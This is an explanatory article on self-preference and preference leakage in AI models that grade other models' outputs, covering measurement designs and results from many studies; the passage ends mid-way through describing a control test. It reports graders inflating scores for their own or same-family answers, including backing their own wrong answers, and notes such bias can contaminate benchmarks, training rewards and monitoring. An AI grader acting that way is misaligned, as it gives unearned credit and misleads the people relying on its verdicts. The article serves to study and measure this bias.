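# Preventing self-preference and leakage in AI models that grade AI outputs

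## How model graders work and how their own preferences get in

A model grader is a large language model (LLM) that scores, ranks or checks the output of another model, called the candidate. The research literature usually calls this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". The grader receives a prompt with instructions, a question, one or more responses and sometimes a reference answer, which serves as the standard of correctness. It writes a verdict, often after a short explanation, and an ordinary program extracts the score or letter from the text.

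Developers turned to model graders because older methods worked badly for open-ended writing. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) notes that expert readers understand a text in context but are expensive, slow and inconsistent. Automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE cost almost nothing, but they count the words a text shares with a reference text and miss most of what makes a story or an explanation good. A model grader costs little and can follow an argument. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 responses, and they estimate that human annotators would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made the approach more credible by finding that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more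 than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

Many grades end up in benchmarks. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversation, originally used GPT-4.1 as its grader, according to *MeditronFO* (2026). Other grades select training data. For the open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers sampled four responses to a prompt, had GPT-4.1 grade them, and trained the new model to prefer the best over the worst. In reinforcement learning, the grade itself can be the reward. In the set-up that *Grad2Reward* (2026) builds on, the model earns a fixed number of points for a criterion the grader marks "true" and none for one it marks "false". A biased grader could also contaminate guardrails and monitoring, according to *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026). A grader's bias misranks models in a benchmark, and a model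 trained on the grades learns the bias.

### Three formats, one response

In an example from Yang and colleagues, a user asks for a very easy way to clean a showerhead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests filling a plastic bag with white vinegar, securing it over the showerhead, letting it soak (overnight works well), and then running hot water. It adds a brief caution about the finish.

In direct scoring, the grader reads this one response and gives it a number. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.5 out of 10 and GPT-5 gave it 9.0. Such scores depend heavily on which model is grading. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from 178 requests users sent to a scientific AI agent, tries to make scores consistent by describing in writing what they mean. An 8, for example, means that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits. Its three graders' average scores still ranged from 5.37 to 6.38 on the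 same 1,602 pieces of work, although they ranked the nine candidates almost identically.

In pairwise comparison, the grader sees the Claude response next to a rival and, instead of scoring them on a scale, names the better one or declares a tie. Here the rival came from Kimi K2 Thinking, which recommended the same bag of vinegar and added an optional scrub with a toothbrush. The responses' scores, averaged across the two graders, differ by an eighth of a point, so quality gives almost no reason to prefer either one, and a grader that must choose will base its choice on something else. Pairwise comparison also gets expensive, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates. Nine candidates make 36 pairs for every question.

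Rubric grading replaces the overall verdict with a list of yes-or-no criteria. A rubric for the showerhead question might have criteria for whether the response names a household material, gives a soaking time and warns about damage to the finish. The Claude response would earn a "yes" on all three. HealthBench has 48,562 such criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion has a weight, and some weights are negative, so a "yes" on those lowers the candidate's score. Specific criteria leave less room for a grader's taste, but they don't eliminate it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that graders favoured their own outputs even on criteria that a program could check.

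### Self-preference and family preference

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to rate its own output higher than that output deserves. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, give a small case. A user wrote "Please list the blue items". GPT-4 replied that it could not see the objects around the user and then listed ten common blue things. GPT-3.5 Turbo just listed ten blue things. The human verdict went to the plain list. As graders, GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with the human and GPT-4 preferred its own response. Both models, in other words, picked their own text, and only GPT-4's choice looks like bias, because only that one departs from the human verdict. (One could defend GPT-4 here. The user did ask for "the" blue items.)

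Family preference is the same tendency towards models from the grader's own developer or series. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) ruled out self-preference by using a panel in which no grader saw its own writing, and candidates still did better with the grader from their own family. *K-Bench* offers a recent case of both tendencies in one grader. GPT-5.6 Sol was both a grader and one of the nine candidates, and it gave its own work 0.83 points more than the other two graders' scores would predict, after an adjustment for its general strictness. It also ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the same family, second of nine, while both other graders ranked Luna fourth. *K-Bench* leaves open whether Sol ranked Luna higher because it recognised a related model or because it assessed quality differently.

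### Two less visible routes

A grader's preferences can reach the score even when neither the grader nor any sibling wrote the text in front of it. One such route runs through training data. Developers often have a strong model write the examples on which a smaller "student" model trains. If the same strong model, or a relative, later grades the student, it meets its own habits of style, format and wording in the student's answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, gave this effect its name. Their definition compares two graders of equal ability, J and J′, where only J is related to the model that wrote the training data. Preference leakage occurs when the relationship inflates J's scores, so that

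E[S_J(y)] > E[S_J′(y)],

where y is a response from the student, S is the score a grader gives it and E is the average over many questions. A grader that is simply more generous than its peer would satisfy the inequality too, which is why an experiment has to compare several students and not just two graders. Li and colleagues count three kinds of relationship: the data writer and the grader are the same model, one descends from the other (by further training of it, or by training on its outputs), or both belong to one family.

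Own-answer leakage occurs when the grader's own answer to the question enters the verdict in place of the reference answer or the evidence, regardless of who wrote the candidate's answer or in what style. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference solution in the prompt and in 3 of 20 with one. But a grader may still rely on its own answer when it has a reference. In an example from *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), the experimenters replaced the name the grader knew with "Lando Norris" in the reference answer. The candidate answered "Lando Norris", and the grader marked it incorrect. The same conflict arises naturally when a fact has changed since the grader's training. This leakage penalises any candidate that is right where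 the grader is wrong, and it probably helps models related to the grader, since they are more likely to share its mistakes.

### What counts as a separate grader

The obvious precaution is to use a disjoint evaluator, a grader kept separate from the models it grades. At its weakest, this means only that the grader is a different model from the one it grades. A stronger version requires a grader from a different model family. The strongest requires a different training lineage, which means that neither model was trained on the other's text and no third model was used to train both.

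It is now common to use a grader from a different model family than the candidate. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) describes a method in which some models write a specification and another follows it. It uses GLM-5.1, which is from a different family than any of these models, as the grader because it holds that graders over-credit their own family's style. *CoEval* (2026) removes any grader that shares a vendor with the candidate from its panel, and concludes that same-family preference then cannot affect the total. That is correct, but the rule does not cover a candidate trained on text from another vendor's model.

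In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) assembled a panel of five graders for a coaching model for dental hygiene students. The panel illustrates the difference between family and lineage. One candidate for the coaching model was Granite-4.1-8B, further trained on coaching dialogues that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote. The table shows how closely each grader is related to that candidate.

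| Grader | Different model | Different family | Different lineage, as far as known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.2-30B | yes | no | no |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | yes | yes | no |
| Qwen3.8-27B | yes | yes | yes |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | yes | yes | yes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | yes | yes | yes |

Checking only model families would allow Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a grader, even though a close relative of it taught the candidate. DeShong and colleagues detected no favouritism of either kind, but their test could miss a small effect, and no dental expert had scored the responses. In their design, any grader, even an unrelated one, may also reward resemblance to Claude, because two of the seven metrics compare the candidate's answer with a reference answer that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote.

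Lineage is the strongest form of separation but the hardest to verify, which is why the last column includes "as far as known." Anyone can look up which company made a model, but most developers do not disclose their training data, as Li and colleagues note. Pombal and colleagues suspect that most models are related to some degree, through training on each other's outputs or on similar data, and they regard measuring relatedness as an open problem.

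### Order and length

Position bias, a grader's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt, can be mistaken for self-preference. When Zheng and colleagues showed pairs of similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 23.8%. In Awuni and colleagues' panel of open-weight models, 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the order was swapped. Experimenters now usually run every comparison in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie.

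Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a preference for longer responses whether or not the extra text adds anything. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded each with a rephrased copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. This bias varies in strength between model families, according to *Judging the Judges* (2026), so a correction tuned on one developer's grader may fail on another's.

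Instructing a grader to ignore irrelevant features is not enough to prevent bias. The standard MT-Bench prompt, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints, tells the grader to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that newer graders that read images as well as text still show order and length biases. Length bias can be mistaken for self-preference, because a model that both writes and prefers long answers will favour its own even if it is not sensitive to who wrote them.

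### The early observation and its difficulty

Zheng and colleagues gave an early report of graders favouring themselves, which they called "self-enhancement bias". The problem persists, though the models they tested are long obsolete. They compared the win rates that graders and human voters gave to six models. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

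Zheng and colleagues declined to call this a bias because they had little data and the differences were small. The graders also favoured some models other than themselves, which suggests that part of the excess came from their general preferences. If GPT-4 valued detail more than the voters did, it would overrate every detailed answer, including its own. A controlled test would be to rewrite one model's response in another's style and check whether the verdict changed, but the researchers saw no easy way to do that without also changing the response's quality.

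A grader's win rate for its own answers is even weaker evidence of self-preference when there is no human comparison. Suppose a grader solves 90% of a set of problems, its rival solves 50%, and their errors are unrelated. Among the problems that exactly one of them gets right, the grader's own answer is correct 90% of the time. An unbiased grader that always picked the correct answer would therefore choose its own in 90% of those cases, and its win rate alone would make it look strongly biased toward itself.

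*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes legitimate from harmful self-preference. It is legitimate when the grader's own response really is better, and harmful when the grader picks its own response although the other one is correct. Roytburg and colleagues call the harmful kind "illegitimate" and describe it as unearned credit. The verdict looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires assessing the responses without relying on that grader.

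## Measuring the bias by having every model grade every other

Other models can supply the missing assessment in a crossed design, where a group of models answers the same questions and every model then grades every answer, including its own. The grades form a grid with one row per grader and one column per model graded, and each model's grades for its own answers lie on the diagonal.

A diagonal cell can be compared with the other cells in its row or in its column. The row comparison shows whether a grader scores its own answers above other models' answers. The own-answer win rate is a row comparison, so it rises when the grader's answers are good as well as when the grader is biased. The column comparison shows whether a grader scores its own answers higher than other graders score them. This is the fixed-response comparison, which holds the response constant and changes only the grader,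 so the candidate's general strength doesn't affect the result.

### Rows and columns in a panel of four families

Awuni and colleagues calculated how much the two readings can differ. They used four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). For each of 194 open-ended prompts, the four families' responses made six pairs, and a grader from each family judged every pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments (194 × 6 × 2 × 4). A response scored 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders. No grader judged its own responses, so the diagonal of the grid, where grader and response come from the same family, measures family preference, but the arithmetic is the same for self-preference.

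Write P(j, c) for the average support that grader family j gives to candidate family c. It has four parts:

P(j, c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc

Here μ is the overall average, a_j is the grader's general generosity, and b_c is the candidate's general strength as judged by the whole panel. The interaction, γ_jc, is the remainder specific to this grader and this candidate. Family preference is the interaction on the diagonal, γ_ff. By convention, the b terms sum to zero, as do the interactions in each row and each column. In pairwise comparison, one response's gain is the other's loss, so every grader awards the same total, which fixes μ at 0.5 and a_j at zero.

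The row method takes the diagonal cell and subtracts the average of the other three cells in its row. The other three b terms must sum to −b_f, and the other three interactions to −γ_ff, so

row difference = (b_f + γ_ff) + ⅓(b_f + γ_ff) = 4/3 (b_f + γ_ff).

The column method subtracts the average of the other three cells in the column. All four cells contain the same b_f, which cancels:

column difference = γ_ff + ⅓γ_ff = 4/3 γ_ff.

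The table applies both methods to the panel's results. The row figures for Gemma and Llama come from the rounded cells.

| Candidate family | Support from its own family's grader | Support from the other three graders | Column difference | Own family's grader's support for other candidates | Row difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.076 | 0.460 | +0.160 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | +0.076 | 0.501 | −0.004 |
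| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | +0.084 | 0.486 | +0.057 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | +0.034 | 0.486 | +0.056 |

By the row method, the Qwen grader is the most biased of the four and the Yi grader is unbiased, but Qwen wrote the strongest responses in the panel and Yi the weakest. Graders from the other families also gave Qwen more than half the available support and Yi much less. When the candidate is held fixed, as in the column method, Qwen and Yi get exactly the same lift from their own family's grader. Across the four families, the candidates' ability correlates at 0.95 with the row differences and at −0.24 with the column differences. Ability here is estimated by Bradley–Terry ratings, which turn wins and losses into a strength for each contestant.

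The row method gets the panel-wide average right but the figures for individual families wrong. Both methods average 0.067 because the candidates' strengths sum to zero. A study with a balanced grid can report an overall figure from either method, but it needs the columns to identify the most biased grader.

The estimated family lift of 0.067 holds up fairly well. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.053 to 0.084, and the estimate stayed positive in all 72 variants of the analysis that Awuni and colleagues tried, ranging from 0.039 to 0.231. But it depends noticeably on one model family, and falls to 0.037 without the Qwen grader. A lift of this size, 6.7 percentage points, could plausibly reorder models that are close together. The median gap between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking of chat models, was 1.09 percentage points, although the gap and the lift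 measure different things.

Position bias complicates the estimate. Gemma's grader reversed itself on 78.8% of pairs when the order of the responses changed. Noise alone can't explain this, because a grader that picks its preferred response with probability p each time, independently, reverses itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds one half, the rate for a coin toss. Gemma's grader behaved roughly like one that picks the first response 88% of the time.

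Counting reversals as ties prevents this habit from being mistaken for family preference, but it also erases any real preference on those pairs. Among the pairs with consistent verdicts, the family lift was 0.211, about three times the headline figure. A disproportionate share of these pairs came from the steadier graders, especially Qwen, so 0.211 isn't a corrected estimate.

### Eight recent models on medical questions

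*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) applied the fixed-response comparison to newer models and to self-preference itself. The study used two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, and 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to the OpenEvidence platform. Each model answered every question in the role of the relevant specialist, then read all eight answers to a question at once, without names and in random order. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked the eight. The ranking didn't have to follow the scores. With the further trials described below, the study collected 13,760 judgments.

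The main measure is a column difference in ranks. For each answer,

D = (average rank from the seven outside graders) − (rank from the answer's own model).

If the outside graders rank an answer fifth on average and its own model ranks it second, D is +3. Every grader has to use each rank from 1 to 8 once, so a grader's generosity doesn't affect D, just as it doesn't affect pairwise comparison.

On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions closer to first than the outside graders did, with a 95% interval of 1.18 to 1.26. All eight graders showed the effect. The table sets this measure beside the two others that the study reports: the same comparison made with rubric scores, and the own-answer win rate. (The two columns of ranks follow arithmetically from the published win rates and average ranks.)

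| Grader | Its rank for its own answers | Outside graders' rank for them | Rank difference | Score difference (0–5 scale) | Own-answer win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
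| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | +0.00 | 18.8% |

Which models look biased depends heavily on which of the three measures is used. Claude Opus 5 looks the most biased by win rate, because it ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals'. But the outside graders also ranked those answers highest, so most of that win rate is deserved. The two Qwen models almost never ranked their own answers first, so they look unbiased by win rate alone, but both ranked their own weak answers higher than the outside graders did.

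The strangest results came from GPT-5.6 Terra, which scored its own answers three quarters of a point lower than the outside graders did but still ranked them near the top. This can happen when a grader is strict with every answer, because its own answers get low scores but still beat the others it grades. The score difference therefore mixes self-preference with strictness, which is why Ansari and colleagues rely on ranks.

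Ranks also limit how large a self-preference can appear. Ansari and colleagues note that the size of the effect doesn't follow the quality of the answers, and conclude that self-preference is a property of the individual grader. The result for Opus shows the limits of that inference. The outside graders already ranked its answers second on average, so even a grader that always put Opus first could only have produced a difference of about 1.0. Opus reached 0.97, so close to that maximum that its true preference could be small or enormous. The comparison is more informative for the two GPT models, because the outside graders ranked their answers low enough for a large difference to show. Sol ranked its own answers close to the top, while the other graders put them near the middle. This matters because OpenAI's models are the most common graders in medical AI benchmarks, according to a review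 that Ansari and colleagues cite.

### What changed the effect and what didn't

A written rubric might reward one developer's style and so create a bias that comes from the criteria rather than the graders. To test this, Ansari and colleagues had the eight graders rank the answers to 100 of the questions on overall quality alone. The average effect was +1.26, almost the same as with the rubric. Qwen 3.8 27B was the only grader whose effect, +0.16, was too small to distinguish from zero. The rankings with and without the rubric agreed on 91.5% of pairs of answers, so the criteria mostly affected the order of answers that were already close.

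In another trial, on 200 questions, they labelled every answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Self-preference fell slightly, from +1.24 to +1.15, and Opus was the only grader whose individual change remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This suggests that hiding the names, a common precaution, does very little to reduce self-preference. The graders respond to something in the text itself, perhaps because it is familiar to them.

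Across subjects, the bias ranged from +0.91 in radiology to +1.54 in family medicine, a spread that chance could easily produce (p = 0.19). The spread between graders was more than four times as wide.

In the longest trial, the eight models played the doctor in conversations covering 200 teaching cases. Mistral Small 3.1, from a family outside the panel, played the patient. Each conversation had eight turns, four from each side, and the graders ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. Self-preference was +0.57, +0.53, +0.62 and +0.61 at the four lengths, about half as large as for single answers. The differences between lengths could be due to chance (p = 0.17), but self-preference was positive for all 32 combinations of grader and length.

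These conversations also best show why win rates mislead. Qwen 3.5 122B's conversations ranked first of eight after two turns and last after eight turns. Its own-answer win rate fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, while its rank difference fell from +0.62 to +0.41. The main change was in the quality of its conversations, but someone judging by win rate would conclude that the grader had lost most of its bias. Opus's win rate rose from 51.6% to 88.4% as its conversations improved.

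Length had a large effect on the grades but an inconsistent effect on self-preference. A single answer twice as long as another ranked 1.31 places better, after controlling for the question, the grader, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position in the list. But models showed less self-preference on their unusually long single answers and more on their unusually long conversations. A simple preference for length in both writing and grading would not explain this difference.

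The study's result for families is more informative than Ansari and colleagues suggest. Graders ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than graders from other families did. The researchers say this figure can't separate family preference from self-preference because it includes each model's grade for itself. But if models had ranked their sibling's answers as neutrally as outsiders did, averaging those ranks with the models' favourable ranks for themselves would have roughly halved the gap, to around 0.6. The gap didn't shrink at all, so siblings must have favoured each other nearly as much as themselves, unless the study weighted the two graders unequally. This fits with the four-family panel, where family preference appeared without any self-grading.

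### Adjusting for strict and generous graders

With direct scores, the column comparison removes the candidate's strength but leaves the grader's generosity, a_j, in the result. Small checks of a benchmark's grader often fail to correct for this. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), for example, had four models grade ten of each other's solutions to a spacecraft-trajectory problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own drafts 0.17 points below the other graders' average, which the paper interprets as a sign of objectivity. A grader that is strict with everyone and moderately partial to itself would produce the same gap.

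Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, removed both effects. They had 12 image-reading models each caption the same 4,500 images, then score all 54,000 captions, once with human-written captions as a reference and once without. They took each grader's average scores for the 12 candidates, subtracted the grader's mean and divided by the spread. Then they did the same across graders for each candidate. A positive number for a grader's own captions means that it rated them higher than the panel usually did, after allowing for its general scoring habits. All 12 models had positive numbers for their own captions, with and without the reference captions.

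Dividing by the spread lets one outlying grader change the results for all the others. LLaVA-1.5 scored Qwen2.5-VL's captions exceptionally low, which widened the spread of scores for that candidate and made Qwen2.5-VL's preference for itself look small, at 0.49. When Koyama and colleagues left out LLaVA-1.5, the figure rose to 0.93, although Qwen2.5-VL's captions and grades had not changed. This kind of measure therefore shows the direction of a preference more reliably than its size.

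### Using human ratings to repair the row comparison

If strong candidates spoil the row comparison, another remedy is to measure their strength separately. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, did this with human ratings and a regression. In slightly simplified notation, their equation is

grade = α + δ_j + β_j·S + γ_j·[own response] + λ·[same family] + η_d + error.

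S is the average human rating of the response. δ_j is how high the grader's grades tend to be in general, and β_j describes how closely they follow the human ratings. The bracketed terms equal 1 when they apply and 0 otherwise, so γ_j is the bonus a grader gives its own responses, and λ is the bonus it gives responses from other models in its family. η_d adjusts for the quality being graded, such as helpfulness or conciseness. If β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero, a response that people rate at 0.5 gets 0.4 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the grader wrote it.

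Nine models each answered 596 prompts, producing 5,364 responses. Three trained annotators rated each response on six qualities, and the same nine models graded the responses too. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own responses a bonus. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet gave almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked its own responses down. The Claude and GPT graders also favoured their families, while the Llama and Mistral graders did not. The bonuses were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most averages lay between 0.90 and 1.0, but the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also small. All these models are now old, so the method is of more lasting interest than the results for particular models.

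The method depends on how well the human ratings capture quality. The annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.28, where 1 would be perfect. That figure understates their reliability, because nearly all responses earned high marks, which made chance agreement high. Still, noisy ratings weaken the estimated link between quality and grades, so some of a strong model's real advantage can be counted as an "own response" bonus. For the same reason, a weak model would seem to penalise itself. The results partly fit this explanation, with a bonus for two strong models and a penalty for one of the weakest.

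There are two reasons to doubt that noise explains the whole bonus. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the older models in the set, also showed one, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human ratings with average grades from models outside the family. Adding a term for length left the estimates nearly unchanged. The regression assumes that people and graders otherwise have the same preferences, so if a grader favors a style that it also writes in, that can still show up as self-preference.

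*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared newer graders with human voters and found bias in both directions. Five models re-judged 4,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Han and Kim measured how much more each grader favoured each company's models than the voters did, then compared the result for the grader's own company with the results for the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 5.5 leaned towards its own company by 0.173, Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 0.129 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by 0.193. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned against its own company by 0.136, and GPT-6 Luna showed no clear lean either way.

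These are row comparisons with a human correction, and reading the table by column changes how the results look. Flash-Lite favoured Google's models by 0.155 more than the voters did, but Haiku, which is Anthropic's, also favoured them by 0.126. Most of Flash-Lite's apparent bias toward Google is therefore a preference that an unrelated grader shares. For Anthropic's models, Luna favoured them by 0.245, even more than Opus did, while Flash-Lite disfavoured them by 0.110. Whether Opus looks partial therefore depends on which of these two outside graders it is compared with. Luna is a poor standard because it ran with its reasoning turned off and agreed with the voters barely more than chance would predict. A fixed-response comparison needs enough outside graders that no single one determines the result.

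### Why a gap does not show who is right

When a model's grade for its own response differs from the other models' grades, either side can be wrong. For example, a model's answer might warn of a real but rare drug interaction that the other models have missed. The model gives credit for the warning when it grades the answer, while the others treat it as irrelevant. The rank difference is positive, so the model looks biased even though it is the only one grading correctly. The difference would also be positive if the interaction didn't exist and the model wrongly gave credit for the warning.

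Adding human labels doesn't necessarily settle this. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of graders in several languages, takes a grader's excess preference for a related model over the human labels and subtracts the same excess for six unrelated graders. Most pairs of related models come out positive. But the human label appears in both halves of the subtraction:

(own grade − human) − (outside grades − human) = own grade − outside grades.

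When all the graders assess the same responses, the human judgment cancels out, leaving the ordinary fixed-response comparison. It also cancels out in a check in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), which found no family preference in any of three families, with effects of at most 0.035 standard deviations. The human scores in *PRIMEAPE* and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* therefore do not help to decide which graders were right. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), graders favoured stories from their own family only slightly. This result and the one from *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* are counterexamples to the studies that find the bias everywhere.

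A check by Awuni and colleagues has the same problem. Annotators compared 400 pairs of responses without knowing which model had written which, and the two whose labels the researchers kept agreed on 266 pairs. The researchers added the agreed labels to a regression that predicts a grader's support for a response. The same-family effect barely changed, from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds, and they take this as evidence that quality doesn't explain the effect. But all four graders judged each of those pairs, so the human label was the same for the related grader and the three unrelated ones, and it could hardly have explained a difference between them. A more telling test would check which side the annotators agreed with when the related grader and the others split.

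Even that test would depend on how well the people in it judge. Arena's voters express a preference, often on questions where they can't check the facts. Han and Kim found that voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine models, while the Opus and Sonnet graders ranked it fourth. Han and Kim decline to say which ranking was right. They also describe an analysis by the Arena team in which 12 models judged 1,460 pairs of responses. Even when all 12 chose the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. The graders might share a bias, or the voters might choose carelessly, and one vote per pair isn't enough to tell which.

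It should be easier to tell which grades are right in medicine, because physicians can check an answer against clinical evidence. Ansari and colleagues have not yet finished their blinded physician review. Until they do, it is unclear whether GPT-5.6 Sol overrated its own answers by three places or seven other models underrated them.

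## Tests where the right answer is known

When a question has a checkable answer, experimenters can tell which grader was right. They can compare a maths answer with the key or run a program against its tests. If a grader prefers its own answer, they can then check whether that preference was justified.

Chen, Wei and colleagues tested for self-preference with 500 maths problems (MATH-500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions of general knowledge (MMLU) and a set of short programming tasks (MBPP+). Their 11 graders were open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each grader compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The opponents were kept the same because a grader that faces only weak models would be right to prefer its own answers more often.

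More accurate models preferred their own answers more often, with a correlation of about 0.8 on all three benchmarks. They were also better at picking the right answer when exactly one of the two models had answered correctly, with correlations of 0.80 for maths, 0.71 for MMLU and 0.90 for code. So most of the extra self-preference was justified, because the models' own answers were correct. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own maths answer on one of these questions, that answer was correct about 97% of the time.

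The 97% is limited evidence of fair grading, because Qwen2.5-72B was usually the model that had solved the problem, and a grader that always voted for itself would also have been right in most cases. Cases where the grader's answer was wrong and the opponent's was right are more informative. In those cases, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time on maths and 73% on MMLU, compared with 55% and 52% overall. Stronger models tended to show more of this unearned self-preference, though the trend was weaker on code.

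The 86% figure is unreliable because it is an unweighted average over the seven opponents: 100% against each of the five weaker ones, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. A model with 72 billion parameters seldom fails a problem that one with a billion parameters solves, so each 100% may come from only a few problems. Each still counts as much in the average as the GPT-4o figure.

### Open-ended requests and weak graders

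A request for advice has no answer key. Yang and colleagues get around this by comparing only responses of equal quality, but someone still has to measure the quality. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the key with "gold judgments", the majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of which was under test. Its DBG score is the win rate a model gives its own responses minus the win rate the panel gives the same responses.

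Their reasoning assumes that a grader picks its own response with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is the true difference in quality, b is the grader's bias, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. An unbiased grader would pick the response with probability σ(δ), so the subtraction should leave only the effect of b.

One of their comparisons shows why the panel helps. On 500 general requests from the AlpacaEval benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own responses a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B, while Llama gave Qwen's responses 50.0%. The gold panel gave Qwen's responses 54.5%, so Qwen had, if anything, slightly underrated them. Without the panel's figure, the other two would have suggested that Qwen was slightly biased toward its own responses.

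The panel is a rough substitute for an answer key. On 100 pairs of responses from two Llama models, it gave the larger model a win rate of 66%, close to the 63% from human annotators. But the panel and the humans agreed on only 74% of the individual pairs, and two independent sources with those win rates would agree on 54% by chance. Errors on individual pairs can cancel out in a win rate, but not when an experimenter uses the panel to identify the cases where a grader's own response was worse.

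Larger models showed less bias on this measure. Against Llama-3.1-70B, the DBG score was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B. This seems to contradict the finding that stronger models favour their own wrong answers more.

Roytburg and colleagues provide a decomposition that resolves the contradiction. Let Acc be the share of comparisons that a model's responses deserve to win. Let the unearned rate be how often the model votes for itself when it deserves to lose, and the earned rate how often it votes for itself when it deserves to win. Its total share of votes for itself is then

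Acc × (earned rate) + (1 − Acc) × (unearned rate).

Subtracting the share it deserves, Acc, gives

Bias = (1 − Acc) × (unearned rate) − Acc × (1 − earned rate).

The first term is credit the model did not earn. The second is deserved credit that it failed to give itself.

Take a strong grader that deserves 90% of its comparisons. It recognises 95% of its deserved wins but also votes for itself in 80% of the cases it should lose. Its bias is 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.035. Now take a weak grader that deserves 10% of its comparisons and tosses a coin every time. Its bias is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.40. The coin-tosser has no preference at all, yet it looks more than ten times as biased as a grader that backs most of its own mistakes. (The two terms can also cancel, so a net bias of zero doesn't rule out unearned credit.)

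Qwen2.5-0.5B votes almost like a grader that tosses a coin. When Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the AlpacaEval responses, it voted for its own losing responses 49.8% of the time and for other models' losing responses 50.0% of the time. Its large DBG score almost certainly reflects guessing. The formula σ(δ + b) does not account for guessing, because it assumes that every grader can see the difference in quality.

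### Replacing the wrong answer with someone else's

A model that fails a question may also be bad at judging answers to it. It will then sometimes vote for its own wrong answer for the same reason that it would vote for anyone's. Roytburg and colleagues designed a control for this, the evaluator quality baseline, which works as follows:

1. Take a question on which the grader's own answer is wrong and a reference model's answer is right. For open-ended requests, a panel of models decides which response is worse.
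2. Show the grader both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability that it votes for its own.
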